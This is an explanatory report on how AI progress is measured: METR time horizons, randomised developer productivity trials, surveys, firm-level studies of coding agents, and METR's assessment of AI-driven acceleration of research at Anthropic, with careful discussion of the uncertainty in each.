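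METR tested this directly in its November update by asking models to design new evaluations of AI. Its staff judged none of the evaluations useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the models are improving on such tasks too. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, when every model had been "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR has too few tasks of this kind to say how fast the gap is closing.

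Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI found a similar gap when it gave six models real tasks from its staff's work. None met the standard the institute expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on its index of AI capabilities, which combines many benchmarks.

The largest estimate of the gap comes from the author and investor Ramez Naam. In November, OpenAI and Google published figures on how well their models do real research tasks inside the companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculated that horizons estimated from benchmarks were 33 times OpenAI's internal 80% horizon and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives the internal horizons as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google, implying benchmark horizons of roughly nine hours and six hours.

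Those multiples are probably the least certain numbers in this debate. The long horizons were extrapolated from a general index rather than measured by METR, and staff may keep simple tasks for themselves or describe their requests less carefully than a test designer would. But OpenAI itself reported that its models do worse on its employees' tasks than on METR's original ones, and it had no commercial reason to say so. Anyone who uses a time horizon to plan staffing should expect a much shorter one on their own work. Randomised trials with human developers measure more directly how much the tools help.

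### Best attempts and long chains of steps

Companies can also raise a score by giving the model more attempts. On tasks of around two hours, GPT-5 always passed a third, never passed another third and sometimes passed the rest. Marking one attempt at each task gives a score of about 50%. Marking the best of many attempts could bring it close to 67%, with no change to the model. The higher figure is a fair measure of capability, and it is useful when a program can pick out the good attempt. Otherwise a person has to read all the attempts to find it, so the single-attempt score is closer to what the user gets.

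Reliability matters more on longer tasks because errors compound. If a job has 100 steps, any error ruins it, and errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 37% chance of finishing (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 90%. A benchmark that tests single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point, even though the success rate on the whole job more than doubled. A tiny gain near the top of a scale can therefore be important, provided that the last few points don't come from faulty questions.

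The calculation also gives a way to test whether real errors follow this simple pattern. With a constant 1% error rate, an agent has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps and an 80% chance of completing 22, about a third as many. METR's published 80% horizons are about a fifth as long as its 50% horizons. Some of the difference may come from the curve fitting, but GPT-5's results suggest that some also comes from tasks of the same length varying greatly in difficulty for an AI. Agents can also notice and correct a mistake, in which case the 37% estimate is too pessimistic. If an agent misses an early mistake and bases every later step on it, checking only the finished work may catch the mistake too late.

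### The August 2026 audit

In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones from public data and concluded that the data couldn't support the forecast. His audit covers evidence up to 12 August 2026 on 62 AI systems and 12 benchmark versions. He recorded 144 dated events, including releases, test results, corrections and discoveries of leaked questions, and traced them to 27 sources.

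He wanted to relate the computing power used to train each system to its time horizon, but only seven of the 62 systems had both figures. Companies had disclosed no usable information on computing power for 19 of the 27 closed systems, whose inner workings they keep private. All 35 open-weight systems, which anyone can download and run, had an estimate of computing power, but none had a METR time horizon in the sample. Adding more systems of the same kinds wouldn't fix this, because the horizons are all for closed systems and most of the computing power figures are for open-weight ones.

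METR replaced the first version of its task suite with a larger one in January 2026, and Costa also compared the seven systems in the sample that had results on both. On a logarithmic scale, differences between systems were about 1.2 times as large on the new version (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.39). A trend that doubled every six months on the old tasks would double about every five months on the new ones. Someone who joined old scores to new ones without adjustment could see an acceleration that came partly from the change of test. With only seven systems, the size of the effect is uncertain, and Costa estimates that it would take about 31 systems to detect a 10% difference reliably.

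His other comparison shows that even the scale used to express a score can change the answer. Six systems had taken both MMLU, a set of exam questions, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version with more answer options. The gaps between systems were about the same on both tests when measured on the logit scale, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. In plain percentages, the gaps were 1.3 times as large on MMLU-Pro. An analyst who doesn't choose a scale in advance can pick the one that gives the result they prefer.

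Of 71 quantitative results, 52 came from METR's current task suite and only six from peer-reviewed publications. By a standard measure of concentration, the evidence was less varied than if it had come from two equally large sources. A fault in METR's tasks would affect all 52 results, so they aren't independent confirmations.

The concentration partly reflects how Costa built the sample. He chose systems and records for an analysis that needed METR's horizons, so METR would be expected to supply most of them, and he says that the percentages don't describe the whole field. The more solid finding is that very few systems have data on both computing power and horizons. A forecast that relates the two therefore rests on those few systems, however smooth its curve, though this doesn't show that progress is slower than people think.

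### Checks on a rising score

The most direct way to check whether a gain is real is to test the model on questions it can't have seen. Sarma and colleagues recommend tests that add new questions every month and private sets with strict limits on access. METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private, and for most models, leaving out the public ones changes the 50% horizon by only 5 to 10%. Opus 4.6 was the exception, with a drop of 40%. Nearly all of the drop came from a few public tasks about optimising machine-learning code, on which the model succeeded far more often than its predecessor. Anthropic said that it hadn't trained on them, and METR thinks the results were legitimate because the model is generally strong at optimisation. Testing the model on new optimisation tasks would settle the question better than either organisation's statement.

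Outsiders should also repeat the measurement. METR publishes its data, so Fithian and ErnestScribbler could check its calculations, and their work makes a large statistical mistake unlikely. But they analysed METR's runs of the same tasks. A full replication would need another team to write its own tasks, time its own experts and run the models itself. Costa suggests that several teams repeatedly test a fixed group of open-weight models, since nobody can withdraw or quietly change a model that the testers have downloaded.

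If an ability has really improved, scores on different tests of it should rise together. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons doubling every two to six months in software, mathematics contests and science questions. Horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled more slowly, about every 20 months. Leaking one set of answers would be unlikely to produce so broad a pattern. However, tests that a program can mark tend to favour work that companies can easily train for, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement between one of them and a test that people mark.

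The last check is to raise the required success rate, because many jobs need far more than 50%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, since measuring one would take many more very short tasks and a single broken task could distort it. Extending the illustrative curve with a 15-hour horizon would put its 99% point at about four minutes, but the curve is unreliable that far from most of the evidence. A buyer with a particular job for the agent can measure reliability directly. An agent that succeeds in six attempts out of six could still have a true success rate as low as 61%, using a one-sided 95% confidence limit. To show with the same confidence that the rate is above 99%, it would have to complete 299 varied cases without a failure. Checking that many results is slow and expensive if a lawyer or a doctor has to read each one, but cheap if a program can do it.

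## Whether users can tell that AI helps them: reports compared with trials

People who use an AI agent at work every day see hundreds of its results without organising a test. Many of them trust this experience more than any benchmark. Their tasks are real ones that nobody has tidied up, and they lose time whenever the agent gets something wrong. They may not know its success rate, but they will almost certainly notice when they no longer have to keep correcting it.

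Users' strongest evidence that AI helps them is a change of habit. A programmer who stops writing code by hand gives up a way of working built over decades, and is still responsible for the code the AI writes. Relying on a tool that doesn't work causes problems that merely praising it does not, so someone who still relies on a tool after several months probably has a good reason.

METR has tested users' judgement in experiments since 2025. In the first, experienced programmers thought AI was making them faster when it was making them slower. In the second, so many were unwilling to work without AI that METR couldn't get a reliable answer.

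### When programmers think coding agents started to work

Simon Willison, who develops the open-source data tool Datasette, has left an unusually full public record of changing his mind. On the last day of 2024, he wrote in *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024* (Willison, 2024) that agents "still haven't really happened yet". He had collected 211 definitions of the word and complained that nobody agreed on what it meant. He also doubted that agents could be very useful while language models treated any text they were given as true. Google's search engine had just described a nonexistent film, *Encanto 2*, after summarising a page of fan fiction.

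Willison was writing about agents of every kind, including ones that would book people's holidays. Programming suits agents better because an agent can run its code to find out whether it works. Anthropic introduced its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, but Willison didn't adopt it for daily work because, he later explained, he had to correct it too often for it to be clearly faster. Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, changed this by getting most of his everyday coding problems right. On 4 January 2026, Willison (2026) wrote that the latest models had crossed "an invisible capability line" and could suddenly solve much harder problems.

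Andrej Karpathy had complained of overpredictions about agents, so his change of mind is better evidence than an enthusiast's approval. In a comment that Willison (2026) quoted on 26 February, Karpathy said that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", though with "a number of asterisks". Martin Fowler, a well-known author on software design, also dated the change to November in a short note that May, *November Inflection* (2026). He quoted Willison's January remark, so his verdict isn't independent of Willison's. He also quoted Adam Tornhill, who has programmed for almost forty years and realised only afterwards that he had written his last code by hand in late 2025.

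A year after the release of Opus 4.5, Willison's *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (2026) added two more turning points. The second came in June and July 2026 with Claude Fable 5. Given a clear goal and the right tools, Fable 5 and the models that followed it could keep trying things until they solved the problem. Using five microphones, for instance, such models located a mysterious beep in a room full of boxes to within about 40 centimetres.

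The third came in September and October, when models became good at 3D modelling and at making games. In September, Willison reassured an audience that people were still needed to design a fun game. Weeks later he told Claude Opus 5.5 to make his boring strategy game much more fun. The model spent 12 hours testing and rebalancing it, and he found the result deeply entertaining.

| Date of the judgement | Who | What they judged | How long afterwards |
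|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2024 | Willison | Agents have not really happened | At the time |
| 4 January 2026 | Willison | Coding models crossed a line in November 2025 | About six weeks |
| 26 February 2026 | Karpathy, quoted by Willison | Coding agents started working in December 2025 | About two months |
| 1 May 2026 | Fowler | November 2025 was an important point | Over five months |
| 24 November 2026 | Willison | There were three turning points in twelve months | From about a month to a year |

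The first turning point has the best support, because two experienced programmers described it within three months. The evidence for the other two is mainly Willison's own account, in a post based on a talk he had built around the idea of turning points. He can't decide whether Fable 5.2 is a fourth, although he published eight releases of his software in three weeks while using it. A user can get a lot done with a new model and still not know whether it is a leap or just another improvement.

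Even the first date is less exact than it looks. In January Willison paired Opus 4.5 with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, as Fowler did later, but in *2026 in LLMs (so far)* (Willison, 2026) he named GPT-5.1 instead. He and Fowler both point out that many programmers had time to try the new models over the Christmas break, so the date partly reflects when people were off work. Karpathy's "basically didn't work" is also hard to reconcile with Redwood Research's estimate that AI was already writing about half of Anthropic's merged code in October 2025.

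Agents could have become useful suddenly even if the models improved gradually. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand. Instructing an agent and checking its work takes 30 minutes, and if the agent fails, the programmer must then do the whole task by hand. If the agent succeeds 45% of the time, the average task takes 63 minutes, so using the agent wastes time. At 65% the average falls to 51 minutes, and at 85% to 39. A programmer could easily remember the step from 45% to 65% as the moment when agents started to work, even though the next step saved just as much time.

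### The 2025 trial

METR's first experiment is the best-known evidence against trusting users' reports of whether AI helps them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the project had 1.1 million lines of code. They earned $150 an hour during the trial, which ran from February to June 2025.

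Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether AI was allowed for each task. When it was, the developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their own working times and usually their screens, and they completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without.

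Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The table applies the estimates to a task that takes an hour without AI.

| Estimate | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | 37 minutes |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 46 minutes |
| Developers' belief after the trial | 48 minutes |
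| Measured result | 71 minutes (61 to 83) |

The slowdown is only moderately certain, because the trial had few participants and the lower end of the interval is close to no effect. It is much more certain that the developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed, since even a 2% slowdown would be far from the 20% time saving they believed they had made.

The participants could forecast how long tasks would take moderately well, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, both with AI and without it. But to judge how much time AI had saved them, they needed to know how long the same task would have taken without it, and nobody does the same task both ways. The screen recordings suggest why they overestimated the savings. With AI allowed, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions, waiting for the AI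 and reading its output. Some said this took less effort. Work that takes less effort may well feel quicker, though the trial didn't test that.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI. They also knew their projects extremely well, and the slowdown was larger on the tasks they knew best. The projects were large and complicated, and the AI lacked the developers' unwritten knowledge. The AI's work was also unreliable. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

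These projects also had high standards, which a test score may not measure. According to METR's *Notas de investigación*, a list of its research notes, when recent agents' repairs pass the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, project maintainers would still reject about half of them. The slowdown is compatible with large gains on small new projects with looser standards. An earlier trial by other researchers found that AI made people 56% faster at writing a simple web server.

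The way a study measures output can reverse its result. When AI was allowed, the developers wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had expected a task to take. Since the tasks took 19% longer, they wrote roughly 24% more lines per hour worked (1.47 / 1.19 ≈ 1.24). A company that counted lines would probably have reported a productivity gain from the same work.

The trial contradicts the developers' estimates but is consistent with Willison's decision at the time. Claude Code came out alongside Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models the developers used most. Willison chose not to rely on Claude Code that spring because it needed too much correction. He gave this explanation in 2026, so hindsight may have influenced it. Still, he seems to have judged correctly whether the tool was ready for his work, which is easier than judging how many minutes it saves.

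### When developers won't work without AI

METR started a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025. Its 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. METR again decided at random whether each task allowed AI, but it now paid developers $50 an hour. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues explained in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they no longer trusted the results.

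Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new recruits (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out that AI made no difference. In April, Bowley (2026) warned in *METR’s developer productivity research* that people were nevertheless sharing the first figure as proof of an 18% productivity boost.

METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because the experiment was missing the developers and tasks that AI helped most. A growing share of developers didn't want to do half their work without AI, so some never joined. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks. One developer avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

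A trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers hold back the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take an hour without AI, and AI cuts the time to 57 minutes on 60 of them and to 24 minutes on the other 40. The average time with AI is about 44 minutes, a saving of 27%. But if the developer submits all 60 of the tasks where AI barely helps and only 10 of the other 40, the average with AI is about 52 minutes, and even a perfectly run trial would measure a saving of only 13%. Randomly choosing which submitted tasks are done with AI can't correct this, because the developer has already held the other tasks back.

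The error grows if the developers who would save the most refuse to take part. If eight out of ten developers would save 13% and the two who refuse would save 50%, the trial would again show 13%, although the average for all ten is about 20%.

TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, looked for signs of this in METR's data. AI made tasks about 6% faster across the whole sample, and 12% faster where developers had expected it to shorten the task substantially. The developers therefore had some idea of where AI would help, and the selection argument depends on this. The difference is modest, but the tasks they held back may have been more extreme than any they submitted.

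Other problems arose after the coin toss. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned that way. If people abandon the unaided tasks that take too long, the ones they finish make working without AI look faster than it is. Some developers also ran an agent on one task while working on another, and couldn't tell how much time to record for each. METR (2026) thought these problems affected only a minority of developers and tasks, and considered them less serious than the missing developers and tasks. It concluded that developers were probably getting a bigger speed-up in early 2026 than in early 2025, but that the data were very weak evidence of how much bigger.

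The first trial may have had a milder version of the same bias. Becker and colleagues listed a possible lack of heavy AI users among the explanations they couldn't settle. But even if heavy users were missing, the developers who took part still misjudged how AI affected their own work.

### What a refusal is worth as evidence

Turning down paid work is better evidence than an enthusiastic estimate, because the developer gives up money. METR was offering to pay these developers for tasks they chose. Suppose a developer would earn $100 for submitting a two-hour task, with an even chance of having to do it without AI. If nothing else matters to the developer, refusing makes sense only if losing AI on that task would be as bad as losing more than $200, because the developer would face only a 50% chance of that loss in return for the $100.

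At the first trial's rate, the same task would have paid $300, and refusing would have made sense only for someone who valued AI at more than $600. After METR cut the pay, developers lost much less money by refusing, so METR can't attribute the whole rise in refusals to better tools. It thinks the main reason was that developers expected more from AI, and that the pay cut was a smaller one.

A refusal also doesn't show what the developer values. The person with the 20-hour task was talking about speed. Another developer compared working the old way to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber, which is partly about comfort. A third said, "I really like using AI!" In the first trial, many developers kept using Cursor even though their work had taken longer with AI, so people can prefer a tool that slows them down. Developers who have relied on agents for a year may also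 be out of practice at working without them, and would then lose more by giving them up than they had gained by adopting them.

To put a price on this attachment, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence because nobody had to pay, a language model had estimated the salaries, and some respondents offered more than their estimated wage. An employee's offer may also be a poor measure of the tools' value at work, because the employer receives most of that value. METR suggests repeating the question with real stakes by taking away some people's access for a month.

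### Faster work and more valuable work

In the same survey, the median respondent thought AI let them do their work three times as fast, but the median reported increase in the value of that work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question. Both estimates could be accurate, because AI changes what people choose to do.

METR (2026) distinguishes the speed-up on tasks people would have done anyway from the speed-up on tasks they do now that they have AI, and expects the gain in value to lie between the two. For example, a researcher might spend six hours of an eight-hour day on ordinary work that would have taken seven without AI, a speed-up of about 1.2. She spends the other two hours building an interactive chart that would have taken 17. The whole day's work would have taken 24 hours without AI, so she can truthfully report that AI makes her three times as fast. But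 without AI she wouldn't have built the chart. If the chart is worth as much to her project as three hours of ordinary unaided work, her day has produced ten hours' worth of value instead of eight, or 1.25 times as much.

A trial that uses tasks chosen before AI was available measures something close to the 1.2, while a survey that asks about speed may measure the 3. Such differences explain some of the gap between surveys and trials, but they don't explain the developers' mistake in 2025, because those developers chose their tasks before the coin toss and then misjudged AI's effect on the same tasks.

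There are also signs that respondents exaggerated. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR suspects that this knowledge made them more realistic, though they may have overcorrected or had different work. Seven respondents put their gain at ten times or more on at least two measures. METR could examine published work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. The sample also probably leaned towards enthusiasts, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

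Respondents thought AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and expected a factor of 2.5 by March 2027. March 2025 falls in the middle of the trial that found a slowdown, but the respondents were mostly different people from the trial's participants and did different work, so the trial doesn't refute their estimate. The increase is easier to believe than the exact numbers, because METR's interviews and the refusals in its second experiment also suggest that the tools became more useful during that year.

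### Comparing two models

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the problem of refusals by giving every participant AI. METR published this pilot on 30 November as a less-reviewed research note. Participants were randomly assigned to use either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6, and all had eight hours of working time for the same task, which was to speed up a program that further trains an existing language model.

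People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to make the program run as fast as people with Opus 4.6 had made it run in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast (8 / 4.4). METR chose the task and nobody had to work without AI, so participants had no reason to hold back tasks.

The drawback of this design is that the 1.8 measures Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.6, not over working unaided. To get the total speed-up, we would have to multiply it by the effect of Opus 4.6, which the pilot didn't measure. If Opus 4.6 made no difference on this task, the total would be 1.8. If it doubled people's speed, the total would be 3.6. If it slowed them down as much as the tools in the 2025 trial did, the total would be about 1.5.

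A time saving can also come from a small difference in results. Speeding up a program usually gets harder as the easy improvements run out. If the people with Opus 4.6 made little progress in their last three hours, those with Fable 5 could have matched their final result much sooner with only slightly better work. The pilot also used a single task whose success a computer can measure, and current models are particularly good at such tasks.

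Even so, the pilot is the closest thing to a controlled test of Willison's second turning point, which he dates to Fable 5. It supports his impression that the model was an improvement on one released earlier the same year, but a comparison of two models can't show whether the improvement was sudden.

*we need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a way to compare AI-assisted work with unaided work again. Researchers would estimate how long each of about 50 tasks takes a person without AI, then time people doing them with the latest tools. The post's example task is writing a basic JavaScript interpreter, which is estimated to take 80 hours without AI. If the tasks took an hour each with AI, testing a new model would cost about $10,000.

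The weak point is the estimate of unaided time. Some estimates by METR's staff were off by a factor of four, and an error that large would turn 80 hours into 20 or 320. Random errors would partly cancel out over 50 tasks. But if the estimators generally exaggerated how long work takes without AI, every tool would look better than it is, and this may become more likely as fewer people remember working without it.

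The other solution is to pay people enough that they agree to work without AI. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. By the rough calculation, going back to $150 an hour would bring back developers who value having AI for a two-hour task at between $200 and $600. Those who value it more would still refuse, and they may be the ones AI helps most.

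## Whether time saved becomes finished products, faster research and economic change

Even a perfect trial of the kind METR has been trying to run would measure only how long tasks take with and without AI. But employers want finished products and laboratories want discoveries, and either could save hours on every task without getting many more of them. Some people who study AI therefore accept only results from outside the task as proof that AI is useful, such as software that customers use, research that experts accept, and higher output per worker.

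Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make the best argument for this standard in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, an essay announcing their new research organisation, STABL. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they think how quickly people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than its capabilities will. If AI greatly speeds up drug discovery, for instance, each new drug still has to go through years of clinical trials. Patients will benefit sooner only if somebody also speeds up the trials.

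Most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks with answers that are easy to check, and AI has improved rapidly on these tasks. Kapoor and colleagues also argue that there is a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on them and how well it does on open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended research and write papers about it, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

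High test scores and small practical effects can both be real because AI improves fastest at the parts of a job that are easy to check, and the remaining parts then determine how much work gets finished. It is less certain that the gap between them is growing, since the models in METR's November tests were also getting better at designing evaluations, a task that is hard to mark automatically.

A lack of outside results is also ambiguous. We would expect slow economic change if AI were weak, but also if it were strong and organisations were slow to adapt. So these results are a good test of whether AI is useful yet, but a poor test of what it can do.

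### How a gain in one step shrinks

Suppose a software project takes 100 hours, 40 of them spent coding, and AI makes the coding four times faster. The coding now takes 10 hours and everything else still takes 60, so the project takes 70 hours, a saving of 30%. In general, if a step takes a share s of the total time and becomes k times faster, the new total is

(1 − s) + s/k

of the old one. Even if coding took no time at all, the project would still take 60 hours, so the team could finish at most 1.67 times as many projects as before.

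Pass-through is the share of a gain in one step that reaches the finished product. In this example, the team produces 300% more code per hour of coding but only 43% more projects (100/70 ≈ 1.43), so the pass-through is one seventh. A company could truthfully advertise a fourfold gain in coding output while its customers saw a much smaller gain in finished products.

The other steps may also get slower. If 15 of the remaining 60 hours go to reviewing code, and review takes twice as long because the AI's code needs more checking, the project takes 85 hours and half the saving is lost. But if AI also halved the other 60 hours of work, the project would take only 40. Pass-through can therefore stay low for years and then rise quickly once AI becomes good at the steps that were holding projects up.

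### Coding agents at 718 firms

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) follows software from the writing of code to the finished product. The two Harvard researchers used data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work. The data cover about 300 million work events, including code changes, progress on assigned tasks and calendar meetings, at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026.

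The researchers couldn't randomly assign AI to firms, so they compared firms that adopted it at different times. Suppose one firm starts using an agent in March and its code output then rises by 30%, while output at a similar firm without one rises by 10% over the same period. The second firm's growth is roughly what the first would have seen without the agent, so the agent's estimated effect is the remaining 20 percentage points. Economists call this a staggered difference-in-differences design.

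The method works only if early and late adopters would have followed similar paths without AI. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because security checks, legal approval and small pilots delay some firms much more than others, for reasons that probably have little to do with how fast they are growing. If firms tended to buy agents just as they were starting ambitious projects, some of the extra code attributed to AI would actually be due to those projects.

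AI assistants, which suggest code while a person types, raised the number of lines written by 12%, commits (saved changes) by 9%, and pull requests (larger sets of changes submitted for review) by 5%. Only the effect on commits was statistically significant. Agents raised lines by 30%, commits by 20%, and pull requests by 23%.

Chen and Stratton then counted how many tasks and whole features the firms finished. Both numbers rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but the rise could have been due to chance. The data rule out an increase in output of more than 12%. If the 30% gain in lines of code is exact, at most 40% of that gain reached finished work. The same calculation with the 23% gain in pull requests gives a limit of about 52%.

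Firms might have finished a similar number of tasks because the tasks had become bigger. To check this, Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long each task would take an engineer, and found no sign that the average had changed.

They trace the agents' missing gains to code review, in which an engineer reads a colleague's changes before the firm uses them. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. Anthropic also describes human review as a bottleneck, so the problem isn't limited to firms new to the tools.

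Firms didn't measurably cut jobs either. For agents, the data rule out a fall in total employment of more than 2.9%. The estimate for engineers is much less precise and rules out only a fall of more than 13.8%, so these firms could have lost one engineer in eight without the study detecting it.

The results are averages for whole firms, including engineers who hardly used the tools, so they understate the effect on heavy users. The data end in March 2026, only four months after the release of Opus 4.5, the model that persuaded Willison to rely on coding agents. The study is strong evidence that firms got little extra output from agents in their first year or so, but not that this is still true with the models of December 2026.

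### More code, but few more releases

In September 2026, MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reported a similar pattern. It describes *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a separate study that uses different data and that Chen and Stratton cite among earlier work. Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and had records of when each one used AI. They used a matched event study, which compares people who start using a tool with similar people who don't, before and after the starting date.

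The effects became much smaller with each step towards the finished product. Some of the table's figures for interactive agents, which write code alongside the developer, come from the news site IT Brew.

| What increased | Chen and Stratton, agents | Demirer and colleagues, interactive agents | Demirer and colleagues, up to autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 30% | 741% | No figure |
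| Commits | 20% | 140% | 180% |
| Pull requests | 23% | 65% | No figure |
| Projects | No figure | No figure | 50% |
| Finished work | At most 12% (tasks and features) | 20% (releases) | 30% (releases) |

The two studies give very different estimates of how much more code people write, partly because Demirer and colleagues looked at individual users, while Chen and Stratton averaged over everyone at a firm. But both found that most of the extra coding didn't reach the finished product. A 180% rise in commits came with only a 30% rise in releases, one sixth as much.

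Demirer and colleagues attribute this to human bottlenecks. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. At zero, the two are like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without more of the other. With a standard formula from economics, an elasticity of 0.25 and equal weights, output is

Y = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

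where A is the work done with AI, H is the human work, and both start at 1. If A rises to 2.8, an increase of 180%, output rises by only 24%. If A rises without limit, output still rises by only 26%. With an elasticity of 1, which would make the two much easier to exchange, the same 180% would raise output by 67%. The equal weights are only for illustration, but they show how a low elasticity can turn an enormous gain in coding into a modest gain in releases.

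The researchers also looked at four large app marketplaces and found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total usage. Total usage is a demanding test of usefulness, perhaps too demanding, because people have limited time for apps and a better app may just take users from a worse one. App store usage figures also leave out software that companies write for their own staff.

The bottlenecks may not last, and the researchers expect better AI to help with them. An AI that could review code as reliably as an experienced engineer would probably do more for these firms than another doubling of their coding speed.

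### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

An AI company's most important product is its next model, so if AI speeds up the company's research, its models should improve faster. METR looked for this effect at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic let METR spend time with its researchers and see internal measurements from training, as well as unreleased models' benchmark scores. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also looked at staffing data and held about 15 interviews. METR did not try the unreleased models.

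The main public measurement is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The scores of Anthropic's models rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and then. The confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it accounts only for errors in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. When METR included other companies' models, the estimate fell to 1.4.

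An outsider who saw only the released models' scores would have found the acceleration less convincing. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that those scores could fit a single jump when Claude Mythos Preview arrived, without a lasting change of pace. The unreleased models make that explanation much harder to believe. But a relatively slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 may still make the later speed-up look larger than it was.

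Faster progress alone doesn't show that AI caused it. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the explanation. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. One employee told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. If progress was 1.9 times as fast and AI accounted for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone would have made it about 1.7 times as fast. At the same share, METR's lowest estimate of the overall speedup would imply 1.08 times from AI alone, and its highest about 2.5.

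Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that redactions had affected its findings, and it reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

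Because of the redactions, readers have to trust METR's judgement. That is better than trusting Anthropic's, since METR chose its own methods and drew its own conclusions. But METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure of 1.3, and a reader who thinks 1.3 is correct can't find out what persuaded METR otherwise.

The exact number matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a criterion for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises it as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just under two and called a higher figure plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the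 company's indicators. These estimates are too uncertain to show whether the true figure is above or below two.

In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the review or see the redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic has now met the criterion for dramatic acceleration.

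### From faster researchers to faster progress

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence because people voted with emoji. Still, a twelvefold gain for researchers and a doubling of progress may both be roughly right, because progress depends on more than researchers' time.

Cotra explains why a large speedup in finding better methods produces a smaller speedup in overall AI progress. AI models improve when companies use more computing power to train them and when researchers find better methods. If each used to contribute half a unit of progress a year, doubling the total without faster growth in computing power would require methods to contribute 1.5 units, three times as much as before. If methods originally contributed two thirds of the progress, they would have to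 improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

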